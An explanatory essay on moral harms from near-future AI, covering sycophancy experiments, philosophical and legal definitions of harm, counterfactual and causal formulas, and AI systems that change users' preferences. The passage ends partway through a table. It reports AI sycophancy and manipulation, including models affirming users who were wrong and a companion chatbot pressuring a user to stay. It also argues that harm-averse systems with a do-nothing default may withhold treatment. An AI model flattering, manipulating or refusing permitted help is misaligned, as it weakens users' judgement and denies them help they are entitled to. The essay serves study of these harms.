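# Moral harms from near-future AI systems: what they are, how to classify them and which to address first

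## What is meant by a moral harm from near-future AI

Moral harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms and wrongs that AI systems cause or enable and that give someone a justified moral complaint. Manipulation and deception are familiar examples. Others include loss of trust in sources that deserve it, weakened judgement, emotional dependence, and confusion over who is responsible for what an AI system did. Many of these cause no injury or financial loss that can be counted, so philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about what makes them harms, how to classify them and which to address first.

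A woman might quarrel with an old friend, describe the quarrel to an AI assistant and ask whether she should apologise. The assistant replies that she did what was right for her. She doesn't call her friend, and over the next year the friendship lapses. She lost no money, the assistant told her nothing factually false, and she liked the conversation.

Experiments have found effects close to this case. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the situation warrants. They tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had voted that they were. On average, the models still affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases. In a separate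 experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Compared with people who talked to a non-sycophantic model, those who talked to a sycophantic one were roughly 25% more convinced that they were in the right and roughly 10% less willing to apologise or repair things. The experiment measured views and intentions after one conversation, not whether any friendships ended.

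It is unclear how the effect comes about. An exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggested that sycophantic replies less often prompt the user to consider the other person's side. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic and neutral AI among 1,099 people and found that a single conversation with the sycophantic AI neither increased the blame they placed on the other person nor reduced their perspective-taking. Perhaps the assistant does not change the woman's opinion of her friend but makes her more comfortable doing nothing.

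### Harm, wrong, risk and incident

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg starts from the view that to harm a person is to block or thwart one of their interests, and that a person has an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by. Thwarting a passing wish isn't enough, and neither is causing disappointment alone. By this test the woman has probably been harmed, because most people have a stake in their old friendships, and so has her friend, who never used the software. A harm, then, is a setback to someone's interests, though accounts differ on what to measure the setback against.

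A wrong, by contrast, is treatment that violates what someone owes a person. Jonker (2017), in *In Defense of Directed Duties*, gives the example of promising Stephanie to help her move house. Breaking the promise is wrong, and it also wrongs Stephanie in particular. That remains true if a neighbour helps instead and the move goes better than planned, so a wrong need not leave anyone worse off. Likewise, if the woman's friendship was over anyway, the flattery may not have left her worse off, but she could still object that she asked for advice and got praise. The objection holds only if somebody owed her candour, and the obvious candidate is the company that trained and sold the assistant.

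Harm can also occur without a wrong. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* mentions the lover who falls out of love, which may change the other person's life but is not ordinarily a matter of justice. Similarly, if the friend drifted away, she set back the woman's interests without doing her an injustice.

Risk concerns possible harms and combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. European data protection law likewise describes risks as "of varying likelihood and severity". One piece of flattering advice from an AI carries a small risk, but the risk is worth studying because so many people ask for advice. Cheng and colleagues cite survey findings that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI.

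An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and here official definitions start to matter. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". The OECD's full wording limits incidents to four groups of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
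- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A lapsed friendship doesn't fit easily into any of these. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's account of the drafting, traces the definitions to more than 18 months of expert deliberation and a survey of how other industries define incidents. That origin may explain the emphasis on things an accident investigator would recognise. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a wider definition that includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, and they list harm to individuals without restricting it to health. The woman's case could count under their definition. The number of incidents counted therefore depends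 a good deal on which definition is used, and a low count of moral harms is weak evidence that few occur.

### Three senses of "moral harm"

The phrase "moral harm" has three uses that are easily confused. In the broadest, a harm or wrong is moral because it gives somebody a justified complaint against whoever is responsible. One test of such a complaint comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. For AI assistants, the question is whether users could reasonably reject a principle that lets companies tune them for approval at the expense of candour. Companies can fairly reply that users like the result. When participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*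 could choose among sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. But the strength of that reply depends largely on whether they knew what they were giving up, and the friend, who also loses by the advice, had no part in the choice.

An older, narrower use of "moral harm" refers to damage to a person's character. Feinberg recalls that Socrates and the Stoics held this to be the only genuine harm; Epictetus thought a depraved criminal was punished enough by being depraved. Feinberg argues instead that corrupting people makes them worse but harms them only if they already have an interest in being good. On his view, a contented scoundrel is "both evil and well off". An awkward consequence is that morally neglecting a child whose character has not yet formed may well harm the parents but does not directly harm the child, provided the child can still pursue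 its own interests effectively. Anyone who thinks a chatbot could harm a ten-year-old by teaching her never to apologise must either reject that conclusion or point to some other interest of hers that this would damage, such as being able to keep friends.

The modern version of this worry is moral deskilling. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines it as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Vallor calls the effect of new technology on moral skills ambiguous, and there is little evidence either way. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature, and it describes only one quasi-experimental classroom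 study.

Lawyers in civil-law countries use "moral harm" in another sense. The French *dommage moral* and the Italian *danno morale* both mean non-pecuniary loss. *Non-Pecuniary Loss* (Wurmnest, 2012) describes this as loss with a personal value but no objective measure. McGill University's dictionary of private law gives damage to reputation and sorrow at the death of a loved one as examples. Such a loss does not require a moral failing in anyone. Countries differ on how much of it to compensate. If a drunk driver kills someone, French law lets close relatives recover damages for their grief, while German law, as Wurmnest described it in 2012, required a shock severe enough to damage their health.

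European data protection law has moved towards a generous definition of harm. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a bank employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to one of the applicant's former colleagues. The court held that fear or annoyance, however minor, can amount to non-material damage if the applicant proves that he has those feelings, and suffers their consequences, because of the breach. Product liability law is stricter. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, new EU rules for products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026 cover psychological harm only if it is "medically recognised". The woman with the lapsed friendship has suffered no data breach and has no diagnosis, so neither law helps her.

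The broadest sense of "moral harm" is the useful one for AI. In this sense, a moral harm is a harm or wrong, caused or enabled by AI, that gives someone a justified moral complaint. It covers all the main kinds of moral harm from AI, some of which also fit the other senses.

| Kind of moral harm | What the complaint is about | Other senses that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about a choice | Non-material damage, if distress follows |
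| Deception | False beliefs, caused in a way that serves some goal other than truth | Non-material damage, especially to reputation |
| Loss of well-placed trust | People stop believing sources that deserve belief | Usually neither |
| Distorted judgement and loss of autonomy | A person judges worse, or acts less by values of their own | Damage to moral capacities |
| Emotional dependence and psychological injury | Distress, isolation or illness | Non-material damage |
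| Delegated wrongdoing and gaps in responsibility | People do through a machine what they would not do themselves, or nobody answers for the result | Damage to moral capacities |
| Harms that build up across many small events | A large total to which each event adds little | Either, depending on what builds up |

The opening case is mainly an example of distorted judgement. If the woman goes on to consult the assistant about every quarrel, the case also starts to involve her moral capacities.

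### How near is the near future?

Some of these harms have already happened and others are forecasts, so it matters how far ahead anyone can usefully look. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls this limit the technological horizon in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The horizon covers the possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI systems and the society that will use them. On this reading, near-future AI means plausible extensions of today's systems, used in today's institutions. Starting from today's systems keeps forecasters from imagining any machine they like, and assuming today's institutions saves them from having to invent a society that uses it.

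As of late 2026, AI assistants draft, explain and advise on almost anything, including quarrels. Companions are chatbots designed for a continuing personal relationship. Agents take a goal and carry out the steps themselves, often with little supervision. What counts as near-future AI changes quickly. In April 2025, Lazar treated it as an open question whether agents would stall, match a competent human at a computer, or go well past that. They have not stalled. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the coding tasks that agents could reliably complete at about half an hour of a programmer's time. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The two measures are not quite the same, but agents are clearly becoming able to complete longer tasks.

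Lazar thinks that trying to anticipate harms is most worthwhile under four conditions:

1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be small.
3. Possible outcomes vary widely, from very good to very bad.
4. People have levers with which to influence those outcomes beforehand.

He calls the second contentious, since new technologies often take years to spread. But he argues that the companies doing or financing the research already own or control the software every sector depends on, so a new model can reach billions of people through an update. The fourth sets AI apart from technologies like human cloning, where ethicists can advise on whether to proceed but can't adjust the process itself. Developers can adjust an assistant, including its tendency to flatter.

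### Objections to anticipating harms

Critics complain that forecasting harm from powerful AI adds to hype, because the forecaster has to agree with the sellers that the product is powerful. Critics of nanotechnology ethics made a similar complaint in the 2000s. Lazar replies that his forecasts say only that certain hazards follow if systems gain a certain capability, and that such conditional statements cannot plausibly contribute to hype. He adds that an accurate description of recent progress may simply sound exaggerated. But people tend to drop the condition when they repeat a warning, and a company can use the remaining claim in its advertising, so conditional forecasts may still contribute to hype. This is more a reason to write forecasts carefully than to stop making them.

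Critics also object that time spent on future harms is time taken from people whom AI is hurting now. Lazar answers that whether one cause crowds out another is an empirical question, and that future harms might turn out to be more serious, which is a point about how to rank harms. He is right that the first question needs evidence, and some evidence supports the critics. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They present this as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. Whether the dropped subjects lose attention depends on whether those bodies take them up.

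Lazar has more sympathy for the charge of technological determinism, the assumption that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. His examples of this mistake include early predictions that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap people in echo chambers. He proposes that forecasters identify features of a system that make an outcome more likely in a given setting, rather than predict the outcome itself. For instance, agents deployed by dominant platform companies will tend to concentrate power further, though other forces may outweigh this tendency.

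The same remedy is also meant to answer the most obvious objection, that predictions about society usually fail. Lazar accepts that they do, and makes claims about tendencies instead of all-things-considered predictions. Such claims are harder to refute, since their author can always say that something else intervened. They become testable once someone names the feature and measures its effect, as Cheng and colleagues did when they varied sycophancy and held the rest of the setting constant.

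Warnings can also do harm when governments act on them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Lazar's four conditions help to show where waiting is dangerous, but they are less useful for working out how to avoid entrenching a bad rule.

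### Did early warnings reduce algorithmic discrimination?

Lazar's main evidence that anticipating harms works is the history of discriminatory algorithms. He argues that the harm so far has been less severe than readers of the research might have feared, because researchers showed early on how careless machine learning would produce biased decisions, proposed fixes, and campaigned against systems that could not be fixed. In a footnote he cites Google's racist photo classification, early search results for "black girls", and face recognition that worked better for some groups than for others. In each case, he says, people identified the fault early and the systems were amended or improved as a result.

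Lazar claims that the harm was modest and that warnings made the difference, but he measures neither. Showing that the harm was modest would require a count of it, and discrimination in a hiring or lending system is hard to see from outside, so a small number of known cases may reflect poor detection. Showing that the warnings made the difference would require knowing what would have happened without them. Slow adoption, existing discrimination law or exaggerated initial fears would each also explain a modest total. The three examples are also an odd fit for the claim, because in each one critics found the fault in a system that already existed, which is prompt correction more than foresight. Lazar partly allows for this when he says that researchers intervened "ex ante (or at least early)".

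Researchers could still test part of the claim by comparing products named in a published audit with similar products that were not, and measuring how much the gap in error rates between groups narrowed in each. If it narrowed more in the named products, publicity probably helped. They could also compare sectors where warnings came before deployment with sectors where they came after. Neither comparison would measure the total harm that society avoided, which Lazar's argument depends on. His account is plausible for particular products that critics singled out, but unproven for discrimination as a whole.

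## When a person counts as harmed

On the most widely accepted view, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had it not happened. A rival view compares the outcome with the level of wellbeing the person could normally expect. The two views often agree, but in some cases a person counts as harmed on one and not on the other.

Suppose a saver would normally end the year with $100. An AI assistant steers her into a fund that leaves her with $80. Without the assistant, a dishonest adviser would have left her with $70. She has $20 less than she could normally expect, but $10 more than she would have had without the assistant. Whether the assistant harmed her depends on which of these comparisons determines harm.

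### The counterfactual comparative account

On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. One attraction of this account is that it covers losses to people who remain well off. A lottery winner who loses half her prize to a thief is still rich, so a definition of harm as causing a bad state, such as pain or disease, would not cover the theft.

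Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They replace "without the act" with a default action, because doing nothing isn't always the natural comparison. For a medicine it might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it would be standard care. The harm is

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y′ (for continuous outcomes it becomes an integral), and

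- a is the action taken and ā is the default action
- x is the context, meaning facts that the action cannot affect, such as a patient's medical history
- y is the outcome that occurred, and Y(ā) is the outcome that the default action would have produced
- M is a causal model, a description of what causes what in the situation
- P is the probability, according to M, that the default action would have led to y′, given what did happen
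- U is the person's utility, a number for how good an action and its outcome are for her
- max{0, …} counts a possible outcome only if it would have been better for her than the real one.

The formula therefore gives the average amount by which she would have been better off under the default, counting as zero every case where she would have been worse off. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

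The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rate is the same, but doctors favour Treatment 1. The formula accounts for this preference when the default is "no treatment". Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the 20% whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1.

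Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its gain in expected utility over the default. This difference is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for Treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility responds only to the difference, so it will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is a number expressing how averse to harm the agent should be.

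A savings example shows what the harm penalty does. Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and high variance. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return $80 to her. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never chooses the extra $10, however strong the penalty, because the trade doesn't change the variance. An assistant that penalises harm takes the $10 if λ is large enough.

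They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that if the person's utility depends to some degree on how things turn out, and not just on which action the agent picks, some change in circumstances will always make maximising her expected utility strictly harmful. A further theorem extends this result to any objective that scores only actions, contexts and outcomes, including reward models learned from human feedback, and it holds even if developers retrain the system after the change.

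Richens and colleagues conclude that such agents are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes. Their definitions support a weaker claim, because they count an objective as strictly harmful if even one of the policies that maximise it is strictly harmful. When the objective is the person's own expected utility, no action can score higher than the one the agent chooses, so a safer action can at most tie with a harmful choice. The agent then has no reason to prefer either. Near-ties may matter more in practice. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, the team found that a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

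### Estimating what did not happen

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of Treatment 1 and a trial of Treatment 2 would each show 80% survival with treatment and 50% without. Those figures fit any harm rate from 0 to 20%, depending on how many of the treated patients who died would have survived without treatment. Narrowing the range requires a causal model of why patients die, and comparable models are much harder to get for friendships or political opinions than for drugs. It is also hard to find out what an AI system's own model implies about harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the system's behaviour reveals this only approximately.

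A simpler version of the account counts how many people end up worse off and ignores by how much. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on a measure of this kind, the share of people who do worse under an action that does better on average. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that such counts can rank three options in a circle. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis:

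| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics only, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who always switched to the less harmful option would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end up with a more harmful option than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing expected utilities instead. If the six outcomes score 1 to 6 from worst to best, all three options average 3.5.

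The formula in *Counterfactual harm* is less prone to this problem because it includes the size of each loss. If the default also stays fixed, every option gets a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. The problem arises when each new option becomes the baseline for the next, as happens when companies test each version of a model only against the previous one.

### The causal account

The comparative account has a well-known difficulty with backup causes. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have been no better off without Alice's theft, so on the simple comparative account she did not harm him.

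Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, respond with a definition that has two main conditions. An act harms a person if

1. the outcome is worse for her than a default utility, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative act, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we ask whether the outcome would still have happened without the act, while holding some facts fixed as they really were. Eve did not in fact rob Bob. If we hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob still has his clubs, so Alice's theft caused his loss. If Bob could normally expect to keep his clubs, both conditions hold and Alice harmed him.

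They add a third condition for what they call strict harm, which is that the alternative act would not have led to an even worse outcome if nothing were held fixed.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome that the alternative would have caused, and d is the default. If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest value any of them gives. Taking the smaller of d and u(o′) excludes any shortfall from the default that no alternative could have avoided. If the customary tip is $20 but a diner has only $5 in cash, giving the waiter $5 does him no harm, and giving him $1 harms him by $4.

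Holding facts fixed creates a problem, which Richens and colleagues illustrate with a drowning soldier. His officer could swim out to him, but one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. The third condition doesn't rule out this verdict, because the soldier's death under the alternative is no worse than his actual death. The verdict seems wrong, since no choice open to the officer could have saved the soldier.

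### The saver under both accounts

The comparative account needs a default action, which here is that the assistant does not steer the saver. In that case, the dishonest adviser steps in and she ends with 70. If her utility equals her money, the harm is max{0, 70 − 80} = 0 and the benefit is max{0, 80 − 70} = 10.

If the default in the causal account is 100, the first condition holds because she has 80, which is less. The adviser did not in fact step in. If we hold that fixed and remove the steering, she ends with 100, so the steering caused her to have 80 rather than 100. The harm is max(0, min(100, 100) − 80) = 20. It is not strict harm, because without the steering and with nothing held fixed, she would have ended with 70.

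Beckers and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure. A self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The swerve injures its driver, Bob, but the collision would have injured him more severely. They conclude that the car harmed him but that the manufacturer can argue the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and let him steer around the obstacle. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict.

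The saver can make the same reply. The assistant could presumably have recommended her usual plan, which would have kept the adviser away and left her with 100. Measured against that alternative, the harm is 20 and it is strict. The comparative account also gives 20 if recommending the usual plan is the default action. Much of the disagreement thus comes from assuming that the assistant could only recommend a poor fund or say nothing.

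Richens and colleagues can also reach 20 without adding an option. Their measure of path-specific harm lets the analyst leave out chosen causal routes, such as the assistant's effect on what the adviser does. To show why both measures are needed, they compare a thief who takes $1 from Bob, and thereby prevents a more skilled thief from taking $2, with a bystander who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that the bystander did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no single question to answer. Beckers and colleagues object that an analyst who can freely choose which routes to leave out can tailor the result. This objection is reasonable, although free choice of a default utility allows much the same thing.

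In the saver's case, the right figure depends on what it will be used for. A regulator deciding whether the assistant should be on the market needs the net figure, a benefit of 10. A customer who wants the company to answer for bad advice has a stronger case for using the figure of 20, because the adviser's dishonesty doesn't make the assistant's advice any better.

### Omissions and failures to benefit

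If Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it, he is worse off than if she had given them to him. On a literal reading of the comparative account, this is a harm, and so is almost every other unhelpful act. An AI assistant that didn't mention a better investment fund would have harmed everyone who might have invested in it.

Both teams deal with this through the default. For Richens and colleagues, Alice's default action is to keep her clubs, so keeping them harms nobody. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him. Beckers and colleagues reach the same conclusions by asking what Bob could expect. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters normally receive tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

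By the same reasoning, an assistant's silence about a ruinous fee harms a saver who pays for financial advice, but perhaps not one who asked it to proofread a letter to her bank. Whether the silence harms her depends on what the assistant owed her, so judging harm partly involves judging duties. She can also have a complaint if the assistant breached a duty to her but she lost nothing.

The accounts also disagree when a third person is involved. Suppose that Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice doesn't know about the plan and has no obligation to Bob. She keeps her golf clubs rather than giving him one, and Eve robs him. On the causal account, Eve's robbery counts as a harm only if the default is higher than Bob's wellbeing after the robbery. But then Alice harmed Bob too, because her choice also caused an outcome below the default when a better one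 was available. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by giving each agent a separate default action. On the causal account, any assistant that could have warned a user about a scam but didn't would also have harmed the user, whether or not anyone could expect a warning.

Measuring harm against a default utility can also miss a harm. If a relative gives the saver 20, she is back at 100 and no longer below the default. On the causal account, the assistant then did her no harm, although its advice cost her just as much and her relative is now 20 poorer. The path-specific harm is still 20.

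### Which default?

Defaults are easy to dispute when an AI system replaces a person. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family says a human would probably have caught it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

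The saver's case allows at least three baselines. Suppose a competent human adviser would have kept her in her usual plan, and a better model would have earned her 110.

| Baseline | Saver would have | Comparative account | Causal account, default set at that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, so the dishonest adviser steps in | 70 | Benefit of 10 | No harm |
| A good human adviser | 100 | Harm of 20 | Harm of 20 |
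| A better model | 110 | Harm of 30 | Harm of 30 if the company could have offered that model, otherwise 20 |

The condition in the last cell keeps good advice from counting as harm just because a later model improves on it. This reasoning does not cover a company that already had the better model but served a cheaper one to save money.

The two teams also disagree about the default in the medical example. Beckers and colleagues think that patients can expect a cure when such effective treatments are available, and they compare each treatment with all the alternatives. They find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, since 20% die after it and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, while Treatment 2 harms 20%. They object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that a drug that works less well than another is less beneficial,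 not harmful, and that medicine normally measures harm against a control group.

They weigh harm against utility, so their approach does not always favor refusing treatment. In their example, leaving patients untreated scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment is better as long as λ is below 3. But their dosing study used values of 10 and 100. At either value, an agent choosing between Treatment 2 and no treatment would choose no treatment, and half of the patients would die. A strong aversion to harm combined with a do-nothing default gives an AI system a reason to withhold help, and developers who want cautious systems could easily build in both.

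Neither team offers a rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where the parties disagree. That is fair, but the flexibility also lets a company choose a default under which it did no harm. Setting the default before anyone knows the outcome, and basing it on what the company led users to expect, would reduce that freedom.

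The default used to measure harm can also change over time. In *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can take a drug that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have risky surgery that would probably restore her to full health, with a utility of 1. If she expects full health, the default is 1 and the drug harms her by 0.5. Once she is used to living on the drug, 0.5 becomes a reasonable default and the harm falls to zero. The change seems harmless here, but it is more troubling if the system being assessed caused the person to get used to less.

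### When the AI changes what the person wants

Both accounts need a utility function for the person, and an AI system can change it. Suppose that over a year of conversations an AI assistant turns a cautious saver into an eager speculator. By her old wants, a life of saving is worth 100 and a life of speculation is worth 40, so the assistant harms her by 60. By her new wants, saving is worth 60 and speculation is worth 120, so the assistant benefits her by 60. If each life is judged by the wants she would have while living it, she gains 20. All three figures assume that her old and new wants share a scale, which neither account guarantees.

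Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a formal model in which an AI's actions can change the reward function that represents a person's wants. In their leading example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but one exposure makes him a believer who rates further exposure at +100. A system that maximises his satisfaction, judged at each moment by what he wants then, will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to do this, but afterwards he would want it always to. They compare eight standards for whose wants should count, and find a flaw in each.

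| Whose wants count | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Locks in wants that she might have good reason to outgrow |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| The person's at each moment | Rewards early conversion to wants that are easier to satisfy |
| Those she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping her to develop better ones |
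| Hers at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Hers at the present step only, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct, such as her wants corrected for bias | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have, each with a veto | Often permits only doing nothing |

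A system that counts only a person's original wants can still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that counts only his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

They propose the veto standard themselves and call it unambiguous desirability. Under it, influence is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the system doing nothing. This test of harm is very safe but too strict, because the most despairing version of a patient could veto therapy that every other version would welcome.

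Their most important observation is that we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is harmful. The same mathematics also fits a version of Bob's story in which the influence looks desirable. For example, the same figures might describe a teacher who brings a reluctant pupil to love music and a system that turns someone into a conspiracy theorist. The difference must lie in something that the utilities leave out.

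One candidate is how the change came about. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that change in itself can't be the harm, because people always form their preferences partly through interaction with tools and other people, and schools and public health campaigns shape them on purpose. The paper proposes judging how a person's preferences develop over time. The development should be coherent, grounded in good evidence and protected against manipulation, and the person should endorse it on reflection. It should also leave her more able to act in an uncertain world. This separates the music teacher from the conspiracy feed better than any of the eight standards. Its weak point is endorsement, because Bob the believer endorses his conversion wholeheartedly. Endorsement should count only if it comes from reflection that the system did not distort, and checking this requires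 an independent test for manipulation.

Another answer is to measure harm by something other than wants. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses a life by what the person is actually able to do and be. On this view, satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as flourishing, and an assistant does damage if it gradually narrows a person's capacity to revise her aims, even if it serves her current aims perfectly. This measure does not change when her wants do. But somebody must decide which capabilities count, and people sometimes give up options for good reasons, as when they have children or take religious vows.

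Protecting old wants too much is also a risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change a person's values in ways that are mostly impossible to foresee. In the paper's simulations, tying an assistant more tightly to its users' past preferences consistently lowered the population's utility. That is a good reason to let assistants update, but it doesn't establish whose wants should define utility.

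The process and capability tests are more useful together than alone in the case of the saver who became a speculator. They point to facts someone could check: whether the assistant gave her accurate odds, whether its maker earned more when she traded, and whether she could still easily return to her old plan. If the answers are bad, her old wants are the better measure of her loss, because the assistant had no part in forming them. If the answers are good, the presumption in favor of her old wants should weaken as she passes up real chances to go back.

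## Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Some complaints about AI are still valid when nobody ends up worse off, whichever baseline we use. Suppose a woman is about to close a companion app for the night, and the chatbot tells her it will be lonely without her. She recognises the trick, laughs and goes to bed. She has lost nothing, but she could reasonably say that the company shouldn't treat her like that.

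The argument that outcomes cannot capture complaints like hers has four steps:

1. Comparing outcomes reveals a harm only if somebody ends up worse off than under the chosen baseline.
2. Some uses of AI leave nobody worse off than under any reasonable baseline.
3. In some of those cases, a person still has a justified complaint about her treatment.
4. Comparing outcomes therefore misses some justified complaints.

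Step 1 only restates the comparative and causal accounts. The disagreement is about steps 2 and 3.

### Setbacks, wrongs and the process of influence

Step 3 relies on the difference between a setback to someone's interests and a wrong. Feinberg points out that nature or bad luck can block an interest, but only human beings, alone or through organisations, can "invade" one. An earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense without harming anyone in the usual legal sense. He later argued that the criminal law should aim at setbacks that are also wrongs, which leaves out wrongs that set nobody back, such as the chatbot's plea. If only human beings can invade an interest, the woman's complaint seems to be against the company and not the software.

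*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) draws a related distinction between outcome harms, which come from the result of persuasion, and process harms, which come from its manipulative elements. These elements bypass or counteract a person's reasoning or exploit her biases, and so damage her autonomy or the integrity of her thinking. Either kind of harm can occur without the other. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system uses rational persuasion to get someone to eat more healthily, and he develops an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm with no process harm. An app that used invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting would cause a process harm with no outcome harm.

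The two distinctions don't match exactly. People have an interest in being able to think clearly, so a process harm can be a setback as well as a wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues also argue that process harms tend to cause outcome harms, because people choose worse when someone has exploited their biases. They also report the common view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act in itself, although other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, process harms matter even when they don't lead to bad outcomes.

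### Four test cases

| Case | Complaint | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to manipulate that fails | Disrespect for the target's ability to reason | The target, or a regulator acting for users |
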